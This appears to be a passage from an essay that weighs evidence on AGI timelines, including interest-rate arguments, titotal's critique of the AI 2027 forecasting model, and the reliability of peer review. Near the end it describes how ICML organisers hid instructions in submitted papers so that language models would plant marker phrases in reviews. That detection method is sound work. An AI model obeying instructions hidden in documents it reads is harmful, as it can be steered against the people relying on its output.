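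Yudkowsky adds that people avoid extreme probabilities, particularly if they have read about overconfidence. If ten steps each have a true probability of 95%, the probability of all ten is about 60%, but a cautious person who says 80% for each step will get about 11%. The list of steps can also leave out other routes to the same result. He concludes that nobody should use the method.

That goes too far, because multiplying conditional probabilities is correct arithmetic. Some people who replied to his post objected that the word "fallacy" lets a critic dismiss an estimate without finding a mistake in it. One of them quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who said that its top forecasters used the method all the time. His criticism describes how estimates like this tend to go wrong, but a critic still has to show that a particular one did.

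Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the objection, writing that any framework which multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They defended theirs by saying that they had kept the steps general, so as not to assume any one design for AGI, and had tried to imagine a world where the earlier steps had succeeded. In that world, they expected companies to build chip factories and power plants far faster than today, which raised their estimate for that step. They also expected more regulation and a higher risk of war, because governments would feel threatened, which lowered their estimates for other steps.

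In online comments, Sanders conceded that he and Allyn-Feuer had given no explicit probability to certain scenarios, and that doing so would produce "much higher numbers". He also accepted that they might have overestimated the damage from a war over Taiwan, because they had assumed that chip production would stay as concentrated there as it was.

Sanders also resisted a criticism about timing. The paper gives the technical steps only about a 1% chance of succeeding by 2043, so if they do succeed, it will probably be shortly before that date, which leaves little time for a war or pandemic to interfere. Sanders answered that the derailments come earlier and stop progress that would otherwise have succeeded. But the paper justifies its high risk of war partly by supposing that AGI already exists and has alarmed other countries. Sanders replied that AGI would exist for quite some time before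 it became cheap and widespread. If the gap turned out to be only two years, the extra risk of war would last no longer than that, and the paper's 70% chance of avoiding derailment by war would be too pessimistic.

Small errors in the same direction at every step would matter more than the failure of any one premise. Suppose Allyn-Feuer and Sanders should have doubled the odds at each step, so that 60% (odds of 3 to 2) became 75% (3 to 1). The total would be 3.3%, higher than if running costs were certain to fall far enough. Both figures are still well below the judges' estimates, so the multiple-stage objection weakens the case for 0.4% but doesn't make a strong case for 10%.

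### What has happened to the premises since 2023

By late 2026 AI could do software tasks that take people many hours, and serious people were arguing about whether AGI had arrived. That makes the 60% that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave for algorithms look low. They had based it partly on past failures. They listed 31 predictions about self-driving cars and marked 27 as too optimistic. They also described a project that, after ten years, still couldn't make a simulated worm with 302 neurons crawl.

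Companies now pay tens of billions of dollars a year for AI models, often to do skilled work such as programming. At least some of that work must need far less computing than the brain comparison suggests. This is evidence that the 16% estimate is too low, though the step requires AI to do nearly all work cheaply, including kinds it can't yet do.

The step about chips and power also looks more likely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that investors would pay for enormous factories if the return was uncertain. Robertson (2026) reports in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* that companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. They borrowed this much despite the conflict with Iran, although a war over Taiwan would threaten chip supplies much more directly.

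Regulation may have become a larger obstacle. AI shares fell in early November 2026, which *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) attributes to worries about stricter rules and permits for data centres.

Progress in software is much weaker evidence about robots, or about whether AI can quickly learn skills that depend on slow feedback from the real world. Sanders's example was driving, which teenagers learn much faster than AI has.

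A reader could reasonably treat the algorithms and the running costs as certain, raise the estimates for fast learning to 60% and for chips and power to 70%, and keep the other estimates unchanged. The overall probability would then be 9.5%. That reader would reject "<1%" but still agree with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders that transformative AGI by 2043 is unlikely.

### Evidence from interest rates

In one of the first-prize essays from the same contest, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in January 2023 that long-term real interest rates, the rates lenders earn after inflation, would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon. Their argument does not address anyone's premises about algorithms or chips.

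People save less if they expect to be much richer later, and they also save less if they expect to be dead. In either case there is less money to lend, so borrowers have to pay more for it. Chow and colleagues express this with a standard formula,

r = ρ + σg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future (including the chance that they won't live to see it), g is economic growth, and σ measures how much they want to even out their spending over time. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

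Their fuller model allows for uncertainty. It assumes that transformative AI brings either 30% annual growth or, with a 15% chance, human extinction.

| Chance that investors give transformative AI | Effect on the 30-year real rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | +0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | +1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | +3 |
| 50% by 2032 | +6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | +13 |

Without AI, the model gives a real interest rate of 2.8%. The US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%, and no real rate in Chow and colleagues' data had ever been above 5%. They concluded that either transformative AI was not close or markets were badly wrong, in which case anyone who knew better could make a lot of money.

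The argument is much stronger against some forecasts than others. An even chance of transformative AI by 2032 should have had an obvious effect on real interest rates. The difference between a 0.4% and a 10% chance by 2043 would change them by only about half a percentage point, which other causes could easily hide, since the 30-year real rate rose by two points in 2022 alone. The argument also concerns a very demanding milestone. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), a later academic version, defines transformative AI as AI that causes extinction or makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year, so AI could do nearly all office work without qualifying.

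Real rates have risen since. Robertson put the American 30-year real rate at around 3% in August 2026, close to an 18-year high. Taken at face value, a rise of 1.4 points since 2022 would mean that investors had gone from ignoring transformative AI to giving it more than a 20% chance of arriving by 2043. But rates move for many reasons. The ordinary 10-year yield, which includes expected inflation, rose from about 4.3% early in 2026 to over 5.3% in October, according to Clark Center Forum's *What is Driving Up Yields?* (2026). The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026) reports that the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, and 70% of that fifth to hopes of higher productivity. On those figures, the hopes added roughly 0.14 of a point. Brooks doubts that AI explains even this much, because yields hardly moved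 when AI shares fell in November. He blames government deficits instead.

Halperin still thinks the argument works. In the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), he said that markets were not expecting 30% growth within five or ten years, and perhaps not within 20. The 30-year real rate was 2.75% when the podcast was recorded in March. He acknowledged that a rise in growth to 5% would be hard to detect from interest rates.

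Other economists dispute the mechanism. Caleb Maresca of New York University built a model in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year and the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes his advice to be cautious about reading investors' expectations from bonds. The safe rate can fall if the gains from AI go mainly to people who own risky assets such as shares, because the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may then expect to be poorer and save more. Chow and colleagues had considered inequality and thought it mattered less, because the wealthiest investors have the most influence on prices. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. Someone who expects AI to produce a cure for ageing, for instance, has good reason to save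 for it.

The most awkward evidence comes from *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026), which examined American bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. If Chow and colleagues are right about the mechanism, good news about AI should raise yields. Long-term yields fell instead, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus moved their AGI date earlier. Thirty releases is a small sample, but the result held when Andrews and Farboodi dropped any three and when they controlled for other economic news.

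Andrews and Farboodi can't say why yields fell. Investors may have lowered their expectations of growth, or thought an extreme outcome less likely, or expected AI's profits to go to rich people who save most of what they earn. But they conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously. If they're right, interest rates can be fairly low even when investors haven't dismissed transformative AI, which undercuts the argument of Chow and colleagues but doesn't show that transformative AI is close.

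Sanders wrote that saying critics had refuted the interest-rate argument "feels overly strong to me". In its defence, he argued that either transformative AGI isn't coming soon or many people with a lot of money at stake are wrong. He granted that they might well be wrong, since they had recently mispriced NVIDIA and other chip companies, but he called their opinion "certainly some form of evidence".

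By that standard, interest rates haven't refuted short timelines either. Suppose a reader thinks that if AGI were ten years away, there would be a 60% chance that investors knew it and, if they did, a 60% chance that interest rates would reflect it. The chance of seeing unremarkable rates would then be 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 64%. If unremarkable rates are nearly certain when AGI is further off, they are about 1.6 times as likely in that case. A reader who began with a 50% probability that AGI is ten years away should lower it to 39%.

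### Burden of proof

Writing about the danger that AI will wipe out humanity, Sanders also suggested that the burden of proof falls on people who predict a departure from the historical record. He noted that nobody has ever built AGI and that no technology that could kill everyone has ever existed. A sceptic can therefore simply point to that record, while people who expect the future to be different need a model of why. He thought this might explain why worried people rely on theoretical arguments with many steps. The same reasoning applies to forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

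However, the past contains more than one pattern. Nobody has built AGI, but the length of the tasks that AI can complete has grown for years, so someone who expects that growth to stop is also predicting a break from the past. Economic growth of 30% a year would be unprecedented, but Chow and colleagues point out that the industrial revolution raised growth roughly tenfold.

The fact that AGI has never been built is also weaker evidence against its arriving soon than it seems. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed that after n failures in a row, the chance of success on the next attempt is 1/(n + 2). If each year since 1956, when AI research began as a field, counts as a failed attempt, there were 67 failures by 2023, and the rule gives a 23% chance of success in the following 20 years. That figure is high partly because Laplace's rule gives the first attempt a 50% chance. Starting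 at 1% gives 11%, and reaching 0.4% from the record of failure alone would require starting at about one in 5,000. The calculation is crude, since it treats 1960 and 2022 as equally good years for inventing AGI, but it shows why Allyn-Feuer and Sanders needed their ten steps, and not just precedent, to reach 0.4%.

How much evidence a forecaster needs depends mostly on how far she moves from a reasonable starting point. If the starting point is a 10% chance of AGI by 2043, lowering it to 0.4% takes evidence that is 28 times as likely if AGI doesn't arrive by then as if it does. Raising it to 90% takes evidence that is 81 times as likely if AGI does arrive by then as if it doesn't. Someone who says 15% needs very little evidence. A critic who only weakens the case for a forecast doesn't need to give a date of his own, but if he also says that AGI is decades away, he is making a forecast too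 and needs evidence for it.

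## A worked case: the critique of the AI 2027 timelines model

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes online as titotal published a long critique of the forecasting model behind AI 2027, after reading both its code and its write-up. Lifland, who had built the model with Nikola Jurkovic, checked the critique for factual errors and later paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. Both sides argued in detail and in public, so readers can see how much each objection weakened the case for the model.

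The model forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. Lifland and Jurkovic defined this as the point when a company can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. They estimated the date in two ways.

### Extending the time horizon

The simpler version extends METR's trend. In early 2025 Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate. Lifland and Jurkovic added their own estimates:

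- A superhuman coder would need a time horizon of 10 years of work (Lifland) or 1.5 months (Jurkovic).
- The time horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. This was a compromise between METR's long-run figure of 7 months and its figure of 3.5 months since 2024.
- Lifland gave a 45% chance that doublings would keep taking the same time (exponential growth), 45% that each would take 10% less time than the last (superexponential growth), and 10% that they would slow down.
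- Making the AI fast and cheap enough would take another 4 months, minus about a month because companies have better models than the public does.

Most of these figures are the middle of a wide range. Lifland's range for the required time horizon ran from one month to 1,200 years.

Going from 15 minutes to 10 work-years, or 20,000 hours, takes about 16.3 doublings. These take 73 months at a constant 4.5 months each, or 37 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The simulation then shortens these figures because it assumes that AI will increasingly speed up AI research. Lifland's median was August 2027.

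### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland gave more weight to the other version. It starts by predicting when AI will score 1.5 on RE-Bench, the test of open-ended machine learning problems. He and Jurkovic thought the best human could average roughly that score. They then listed what such an AI would still be unable to do, and estimated how many months it would take to close each gap at the 2024 pace of progress. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch did the same.

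| What the AI still has to learn | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks that take people a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions, with no automatic tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that affect each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Working fast and cheaply enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
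| Anything they had overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The simulation draws a value for each gap from the forecaster's range, adds the values, and again shortens the total to account for AI's help with research. The medians were 2027 for Jurkovic, December 2028 for Lifland and 2032 for FutureSearch. All three used the same method, so the five-year spread comes from their different judgements about the inputs.

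titotal found that even the part of this version that looked most like data analysis was judgement. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores, which pointed to a score of 1.5 in 2026. The simulation didn't use the curve. It used dates that each forecaster had chosen, which in Lifland's case ranged from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal at first accused them of leaving these dates out of the write-up, then found them in a table and apologized.

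The curve also needed an assumed upper limit on the score. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders AI 2027* set it at about 2, and the first posted version said that changing the limit made little difference. That version had tested only limits well above 1.5, and with a limit of 1.4 AI would never reach 1.5. The current text adds the words "within this range" to the claim. When titotal estimated the limit from the data instead of assuming it, the curve levelled off near the scores AI already had. Lifland reasonably replied that this was no better, since known solutions scored 1 and AI was still at about 0.6. But he agreed that the RE-Bench step served little purpose, and left it out of his next model.

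### A curve that reaches infinity

titotal's main target was the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, then n doublings take

T(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10T(1 − 0.9ⁿ)

The total can never exceed 10T, however many doublings there are. With T at 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around the end of 2028, even without accounting for AI's help with research.

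| Doublings | Time horizon | Months if each takes 10% less | Months if all take 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 hours | 18 | 23 |
| 10 | 1.6 work-months | 29 | 45 |
| 15 | 4 work-years | 36 | 68 |
| 20 | 131 work-years | 40 | 90 |
| 30 | 134,000 work-years | 43 | 135 |
| No limit | Infinite | 45 | Never |

When titotal used the formula to calculate the time horizon in 2030, the result was a complex number. That isn't a serious fault in itself, because the simulation stops once the AI reaches the required time horizon. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Mowshowitz considers nonsense an acceptable output for dates after a singularity.

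The curve is harder to defend shortly before the 45 months are up, when it takes AI from tasks of 1,000 work-years to tasks of 10,000 in about five weeks. titotal asked what could cause this. A company would not gain much computing power, data or staff in five weeks, and the simulation counts AI's help with research separately.

The superexponential curve also makes the starting time horizon almost irrelevant. If AI had begun with a time horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, it would need about 36 more doublings. At a constant 4.5 months each, those doublings would add 13 years. On the superexponential curve, they delay a time horizon of 10 work-years by only eight months. A Reddit user tried 15 nanoseconds in the full simulation. The median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

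Lifland and his colleagues replied that anyone who lowers the starting point must also lengthen the first doubling, because in their view doublings get easier as the AI becomes more capable, not as time passes. On that rule, an AI that started at 15 nanoseconds would need about 16 years for its first doubling and 160 years to reach 15 minutes. This answers the objection, since nobody had proposed starting at 15 nanoseconds. However, the reply assumes that doublings get steadily easier as tasks get longer, which titotal also disputed.

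### What supported the curve

One of the arguments for the superexponential curve actually counted against it. Lifland and Jurkovic thought superexponential growth was more likely because companies now release models sooner after training them. According to rumour, OpenAI held GPT-4 back for seven months, while xAI released Grok 3 after about one. But if older models were ready long before their release, release dates make recent progress look faster than it was. Lifland and Jurkovic accepted this and marked the argument as mistaken.

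The AI 2027 authors also cited the recent fall in METR's doubling time from 7 months to 3.5. titotal replied that a new training method could have caused a temporary jump or a move to a faster but steady pace. The authors agreed that the data were not strong evidence for their curve.

That left two theoretical arguments for faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons. The first is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length has, in effect, an infinite time horizon, so if a finite amount of progress can produce such an AI, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. The second is that long tasks depend on a few general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes. An AI that has learned these well enough for a one-year project may need little more for a two-year project, whereas going from one minute to two may require many unrelated pieces of knowledge. titotal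 doubted the second argument, partly because AI learns from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short ones.

Lifland became more confident in the superexponential curve after the critique. In August 2026 he told AXRP that he had originally given the two shapes equal weight because he knew of little empirical support for superexponential growth and many people disagreed with him. He now gives superexponential growth about 90%. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, asked why the time horizon should become infinite in 2027 and not in 2053, and Lifland said this was perhaps the method's biggest limitation.

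Neither argument gives a date. To choose the rate of speed-up, Lifland wrote down how hard he thought various jumps in task length would be, without looking at what his answers implied. The formula did not match his answers well because it speeds up too much while tasks are still short. For the next model, he chose a typical figure of 8% less time for each successive doubling, instead of 10%. That small change increases the time until the time horizon becomes infinite from 10 times the length of the first doubling to 12.5 times. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the total rises from 45 months to about 56. titotal was therefore right that the evidence could not support the curve's dates, though growth might still turn out to be superexponential.

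### Errors in the code and the graph

titotal found a plain error by running the simulation backwards. It implied that AI research in early 2025 was going 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had guessed that AI tools were adding between 3% and 30%. For some earlier years it even implied that research had gone more slowly than it would have without any AI.

The cause was a mistake in how the code increased AI's help over time. Suppose AI makes progress 1.1 times as fast today and a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. Lifland had meant to interpolate the extra speed, from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway along, the extra would be √(0.1 × 7.5), or 0.87, making progress 1.87 times as fast. The code instead interpolated the whole multiplier, which gave √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. Correcting this made the median of the time-horizon version nine months later.

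The correction also made the superexponential curve fit METR's past data much better and the exponential curve fit it worse. The authors said the good fit was largely luck, because they had not compared the curve with past data before publishing it.

The graph that most readers saw also had problems. AI 2027 showed it beside the story, and Alexander and Kokotajlo later shared versions with new results added, as early evidence for the forecast. titotal pointed out that the simulation had not produced the graph. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, not 10%. It placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15, and left out the two oldest models, which would have made the fit look worse. Months later the AI 2027 authors found another error, which meant the line did not match the caption either.

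They apologized and said they had run out of time to draw a typical path from the simulation. They also argued that the mistake had weakened their case. The published line rose faster in 2025 than the simulation's typical path, so new AI models would have looked further ahead of schedule against the correct line. That is a fair defence against the suspicion that they drew the line to flatter their forecast, but it does not help readers who had taken a good match with the line as a successful test of the model.

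Another critic, Peter Johnson, had already prompted larger changes in May 2025, and he also received $500. The most important change accounted better for diminishing returns to research, which added 13 months to the forecast in the time-horizon version. Together, the corrections moved Lifland's median in that version from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland and Kokotajlo first replied that titotal's criticisms would not significantly change their overall median, but Lifland later edited the reply to admit that they might. The two still held that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, which is consistent with a 30% probability.

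### Six futures from the same data

Even a bug-free model would have had to assume a curve, and titotal showed that METR's 11 data points gave little basis for choosing one. Two curves, each with three parameters, fitted the data almost equally well, but by 2030 one made the time horizon infinite and the other put it at a few months. titotal then drew six curves and offered a plausible excuse for ignoring the data each one did not fit.

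| Assumption | Date on Jurkovic's requirement | Date on Lifland's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| Jurkovic's superexponential curve, with AI's help | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The fast pace since 2024 is permanent | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gently | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

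titotal endorsed none of these, and the authors liked the exercise enough to say that it would have suited their own blog. Mowshowitz thought that the model had, if anything, understated the uncertainty. The table counts against anyone who treats 2027 as the result of a calculation, but it also counts against confidence that a superhuman coder is decades away. Five of the six curves reach Lifland's demanding requirement by 2035.

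### Whether a flawed model is better than none

titotal also objected to how people were using the model. Readers were making life decisions because of what titotal called a "shoddy toy model". Physicists expect a model to have either a strong theoretical basis or a good match with existing data before anyone relies on it, and in titotal's view this one had neither. The critique recommended plans that would work however AI turned out.

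Lifland answered that people can't avoid decisions that depend on AI timelines. Someone considering law school can estimate the chance that AGI will arrive before the degree pays off. If she enrols without estimating it, she is acting as though the chance were small. Lifland would rather adjust a rough model by judgement than use judgement alone. Mowshowitz agreed, and argued that the criticisms changed the dates but not the central idea that AI will speed up its own development. He also agreed with titotal that the list of gaps was mostly guesswork, and would have used it to inform his intuition rather than include it in the calculation.

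A rough model can be worse than none if its precision persuades people to trust a guess. One commenter gave the example of the economist Paul Samuelson, who forecast that the Soviet economy would overtake America's. Lifland accepted that having to choose so many numbers himself was a reason to distrust the result, and in December 2025 he and his colleagues added a warning that the forecast relied heavily on intuition. Still, their model did more than repeat what they already believed, since it was a large part of why Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028. It helped them see what their assumptions implied, but it was weak evidence for 2027, even though many readers took it as independent support for that date.

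### What the critique refuted

titotal showed that parts of the argument were wrong: the code for AI's help with research, the inference from release dates, and the graph as a picture of the model. The superexponential curve is a different case. The critique undercut it by showing that the reasons for its particular shape were poor, but gave no strong evidence that growth would not speed up.

The critique also did not rule out superhuman coders arriving by 2027. Lifland calculated that someone who completely rejected superexponential growth but accepted the rest of the model should still give that outcome more than a 10% chance. The difference between 10% and 55% matters a great deal to anyone making plans, and the critics won a substantial correction on that point. But the probabilities in the April forecast have not yet been scored against events.

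The AI Futures Project replaced the model in December 2025 without withdrawing its main claim. The new model forecasts when the Automated Coder will arrive, instead of the superhuman coder. It has its own inputs and faults, so a critic who wants to refute the group's current dates needs a new critique.

Events have since moved in the authors' favour, and by November 2026 they expected AI to surpass the best human researchers during 2027. If a superhuman coder arrives by the end of that year, the original time-horizon model, with its bugs, would score better on that question than the corrected one, because it gave about a 55% chance of this and the corrected model gave about 30%. The better score would reflect luck rather than good reasoning, since the bugs happened to push the date in the right direction. If METR's future measurements showed each doubling taking about 10% less time than the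 last, that would be evidence for the curve and could support a better argument, but Lifland and Jurkovic did not have that evidence in April 2025.

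## Weighing preprints, blog posts and peer-reviewed papers

titotal posted the critique of AI 2027 on a blog and on two online forums, under a pseudonym and without peer review. titotal still found real errors, and Lifland and his colleagues corrected them. A rebuttal can therefore be right without having passed peer review. Review matters mostly to readers who can't check a rebuttal themselves and need some other reason to trust it.

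Few of the main timeline forecasts have passed journal review either.

| Work | Where it appeared | Who checked it first |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | Its own website, April 2025 | Dozens of invited readers |
| titotal's critique | A blog and forums, June 2025 | Lifland, for factual errors |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, 2023 | No referees |
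| Sarma and colleagues | RAND, 2026 | RAND's own quality assurance team |
| Grace and colleagues | arXiv, January 2024, then a journal, October 2025 | Referees, for the journal version |

RAND's review process resembles a journal's, except that RAND runs it on its own work. Language models wrote most of the first draft of the review by Sarma and colleagues, and people directed, checked and revised it. People who commented on it include both Kokotajlo and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who expects AI to change the economy slowly.

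Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers in October 2023, and the journal version came out two years later. METR's long-run estimate was that the length of task AI can complete doubles every seven months. At that rate, it would have grown eightfold in the 21 months between the preprint and the journal article. Sarma and colleagues cite the survey as "Grace et al., 2025", so a reader could easily mistake its results for what researchers thought in 2025, after AI 2027 came out.

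If a journal had taken 21 months to publish AI 2027, the scenario would have appeared in January 2027, at the start of the year in which AI takes over coding in the story. Posting a preprint avoids most of this delay, because people can read it while the referees work. The survey's preprint reported its main result, a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, in January 2024, and the journal version also gave 2047.

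### What referees check

A journal editor sends a paper to a few experts, who judge whether the methods are sound, the conclusions follow, and the work is new and interesting enough to publish. AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, which review papers in much the same way but on a fixed timetable of a few months. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) allows two hours for a proper conference review. In that time a referee could notice that the AI 2027 time horizon becomes infinite on a finite date, but she probably wouldn't run the simulation backwards, which is how titotal found the coding error. She also can't check whether a forecast will come true.

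Referees look for novelty as well as accuracy, so they may reject a rebuttal that is correct but offers little that is new. For example, a rebuttal might show that one of a forecast's inputs is wrong and that fixing it moves the date by nine months. That could matter a great deal to people who rely on the forecast and still look too minor for a conference.

Comparing preprints with the versions that journals later publish is one way to see what review adds. Liam Brierley and colleagues did this in 2022 for biomedical papers from the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. The conclusions in the abstract had changed noticeably in 17% of the papers about Covid-19 and 7% of the others, though most of those changes did not alter the main message. Clarissa Carneiro and colleagues found in 2020 that published biomedical papers reported about five percentage points more of the details readers need,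 such as how the researchers chose their sample, than preprints did. Comparing preprints with their published versions leaves out the preprints that no journal accepted, where review may have done the most good. Both studies also come from medicine, where journals have detailed reporting rules that don't exist for work on AI timelines.

### Two committees, one paper

Acceptance also depends on who happens to review a paper. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, gave about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, and the 2021 organisers repeated the experiment. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the results of the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports those of the second.

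| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement if both had accepted papers at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | About 49% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

Acceptance by one committee was limited evidence of what other experts would think. In 2021, if one committee accepted a paper, the other had a 49% chance of accepting it too, compared with 15% if the first rejected it. Many of the disagreements were over borderline papers. The disagreement rate falls from 23% to 16% if a "weak yes" and a "no", or a "weak no" and a "yes", count as agreement. But the committees agreed least about which papers were best. One picked 29 to highlight and the other 25, and only three papers were on both lists.

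Most of this disagreement was probably about how interesting the papers were, which two committees can judge differently without either missing a mistake. But some of it was about mistakes. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that the conference rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because it considered them fatally flawed. One of the four had been chosen as a highlight. In two more cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal.

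Cortes and Lawrence also tracked citations of the 2014 papers. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations seven years later. Among 680 rejected papers that they traced to other outlets, higher scores did go with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations measure influence, and a wrong paper can be very influential, so these results are weak evidence about accuracy. Still, they suggest that peer review will remove some bad rebuttals but can't be relied on to single out the best.

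Peer review may also be less reliable now than the experiments suggest, because submissions have grown so much. NeurIPS received 9,122 submissions in 2021 and 30,709 in 2026, and *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* calculates that reviewing the 2026 papers properly would take 184,000 hours. ICLR, another large conference, will probably receive more than 60,000 for 2027. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) gives ICLR's official count for 2026 as 76,139 reviews by 18,054 people, or about four each. According to *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), the average ICLR review shrank from 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026, and reviewers became less confident in their own judgements. It cautions that other things also changed, including a new ICLR requirement that every submission have an author registered as a reviewer. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) describes a model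 in which overworked reviewers make more mistakes, so more authors take a chance on submitting, which makes more work for reviewers.

Some reviewers now have AI write their reviews. The organisers of ICML, the third of these conferences, hid an instruction in every paper submitted for 2026 for language models to include two phrases in their reviews, picked at random from a list of 170,000. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, report that the organisers caught 506 reviewers who had used language models in 795 reviews after agreeing not to. That was about 1% of all reviews, and the conference rejected 497 papers in response. The method catches only careless reviewers who paste in what the AI wrote, so the real number was probably higher. The organisers did not assess the quality of the reviews.

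None of this proves that decisions have become more arbitrary. NeurIPS grew more than fivefold between 2014 and 2021, and its committees disagreed about as often in both years. But a rebuttal's acceptance at a 2026 conference is weaker evidence than readers might think that somebody checked it carefully.

### Should AI 2027 have gone to a journal?

In the Marginal Revolution post *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen recommended titotal's critique and considered the episode a vindication of his long-standing view that "AI doom talk needs traditional peer review and formal modeling".

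Mowshowitz called this absurd, writing "This is the peer! This is the review!" AI 2027 had published its model, a physicist had gone through it line by line and shared the code behind the critique, and its authors had been able to respond before the critique came out. Mowshowitz thought this was how review should work, and he considers traditional peer review in this field completely broken.

People who took Cowen's side answered that a journal would have done the same work before publication. An editor with no stake in the forecast would have chosen anonymous referees, and the authors would have had to satisfy that editor, whereas in the open exchange they decided for themselves which criticisms to accept. Far more people saw AI 2027 than will ever see the critique, and most of them lacked the time or training to check the model. The long supporting analysis made it look as though somebody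 had checked it. Journal review also wouldn't have stopped titotal from writing a critique later.

The review before publication supports Cowen more than Mowshowitz allows. The AI 2027 team asked for criticism, and the story went through dozens of drafts with comments from dozens of people. But the timelines model received perhaps 5% as much effort as the story. The team sent the model's write-up to everyone who saw the later drafts, and almost nobody looked at it. The FutureSearch forecasters studied it, but mainly to supply their own numbers. Nobody raised the objections that titotal later made. An editor might have helped most by making sure somebody read the write-up.

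Open critique also depends on who takes an interest. At first, titotal was content to ignore AI 2027 and wait for its predictions to fail, and decided to critique it only as it kept spreading, including through a video with millions of views. A forecast that reaches only a few hundred officials might never attract such a critic, though it could do as much harm.

Peer review would probably have improved the timelines model, since any careful referee would have asked what could justify a curve that reaches infinity. But if the journal had been as slow as the one that published the survey, the review would have arrived after the AI Futures Project had replaced the model. The team could have published quickly and still had the model reviewed by posting a preprint and submitting it to a journal at the same time.

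Cowen's argument about forecasts doesn't carry over to rebuttals. He called titotal's post excellent and said it vindicated him, although it hadn't been peer reviewed. If only peer-reviewed criticism counted, the post couldn't have supported that claim.

### Where a rebuttal can appear

A critic of an AI paper may have trouble getting the critique peer reviewed. In *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out that the large AI conferences have no editors who can retract a paper or attach a correction to it. ICLR lets people comment publicly on submissions, but few readers see the comments. Smaller outlets publish critiques, but these have little effect. One reply to a famous paper, published in the online journal Distill, had 2% as many citations as the original.

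Most critics therefore turn to blogs and social media, which Schaeffer and colleagues call "digital frontier justice". The person with more followers may win the argument, and the posts may be gone in five years. Researchers can also dismiss criticism of their flawed paper by pointing out that the paper passed peer review and the criticism didn't.

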